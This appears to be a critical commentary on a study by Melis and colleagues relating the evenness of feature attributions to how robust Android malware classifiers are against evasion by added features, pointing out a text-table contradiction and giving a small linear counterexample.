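On the older apps, evenness and robustness are clearly correlated. On the newer apps, the correlation is much weaker for the linear classifiers. According to the study's text, the correlations on the newer apps are significant at the 0.01 level for both measures in all cases, but this contradicts its table, where the rank correlation with E₂ for ridge regression is only 0.08.

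Integrated gradients gives the same result as gradient times input for the four linear classifiers, and it brings no improvement for SVM-RBF. The plain gradient has no correlation for linear models because it is the same for every app, so the conclusion that it is unreliable is based only on SVM-RBF. None of the five classifiers is a neural network.

Most of the correlations compare apps within one classifier, and they don't account for how confident the classifier was before the attack. An app with a very high score takes more added features to disguise, regardless of its attributions. Melis and colleagues propose evenness as a quick way to choose the most robust of several models, which requires comparing classifiers. They found that evenness correlates with the detection rate under attack, but only across these five classifiers. Sec-SVM also spreads its weights as a defence, so it was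 likely to have both even attributions and a high detection rate under attack. Fooling it took more than 20 added features on average, but its detection rate on unaltered apps was slightly lower.

Evenly spread attributions don't guarantee robustness. Suppose a linear detector computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 5x₅ and flags any app that scores 0 or more. An app with only the first four features scores 4, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives each of them an attribution of 1, which is perfectly even. But adding the fifth feature lowers the score to −1 and reverses the verdict. Integrated gradients gives this missing feature an attribution of zero, while its plain gradient is −5.
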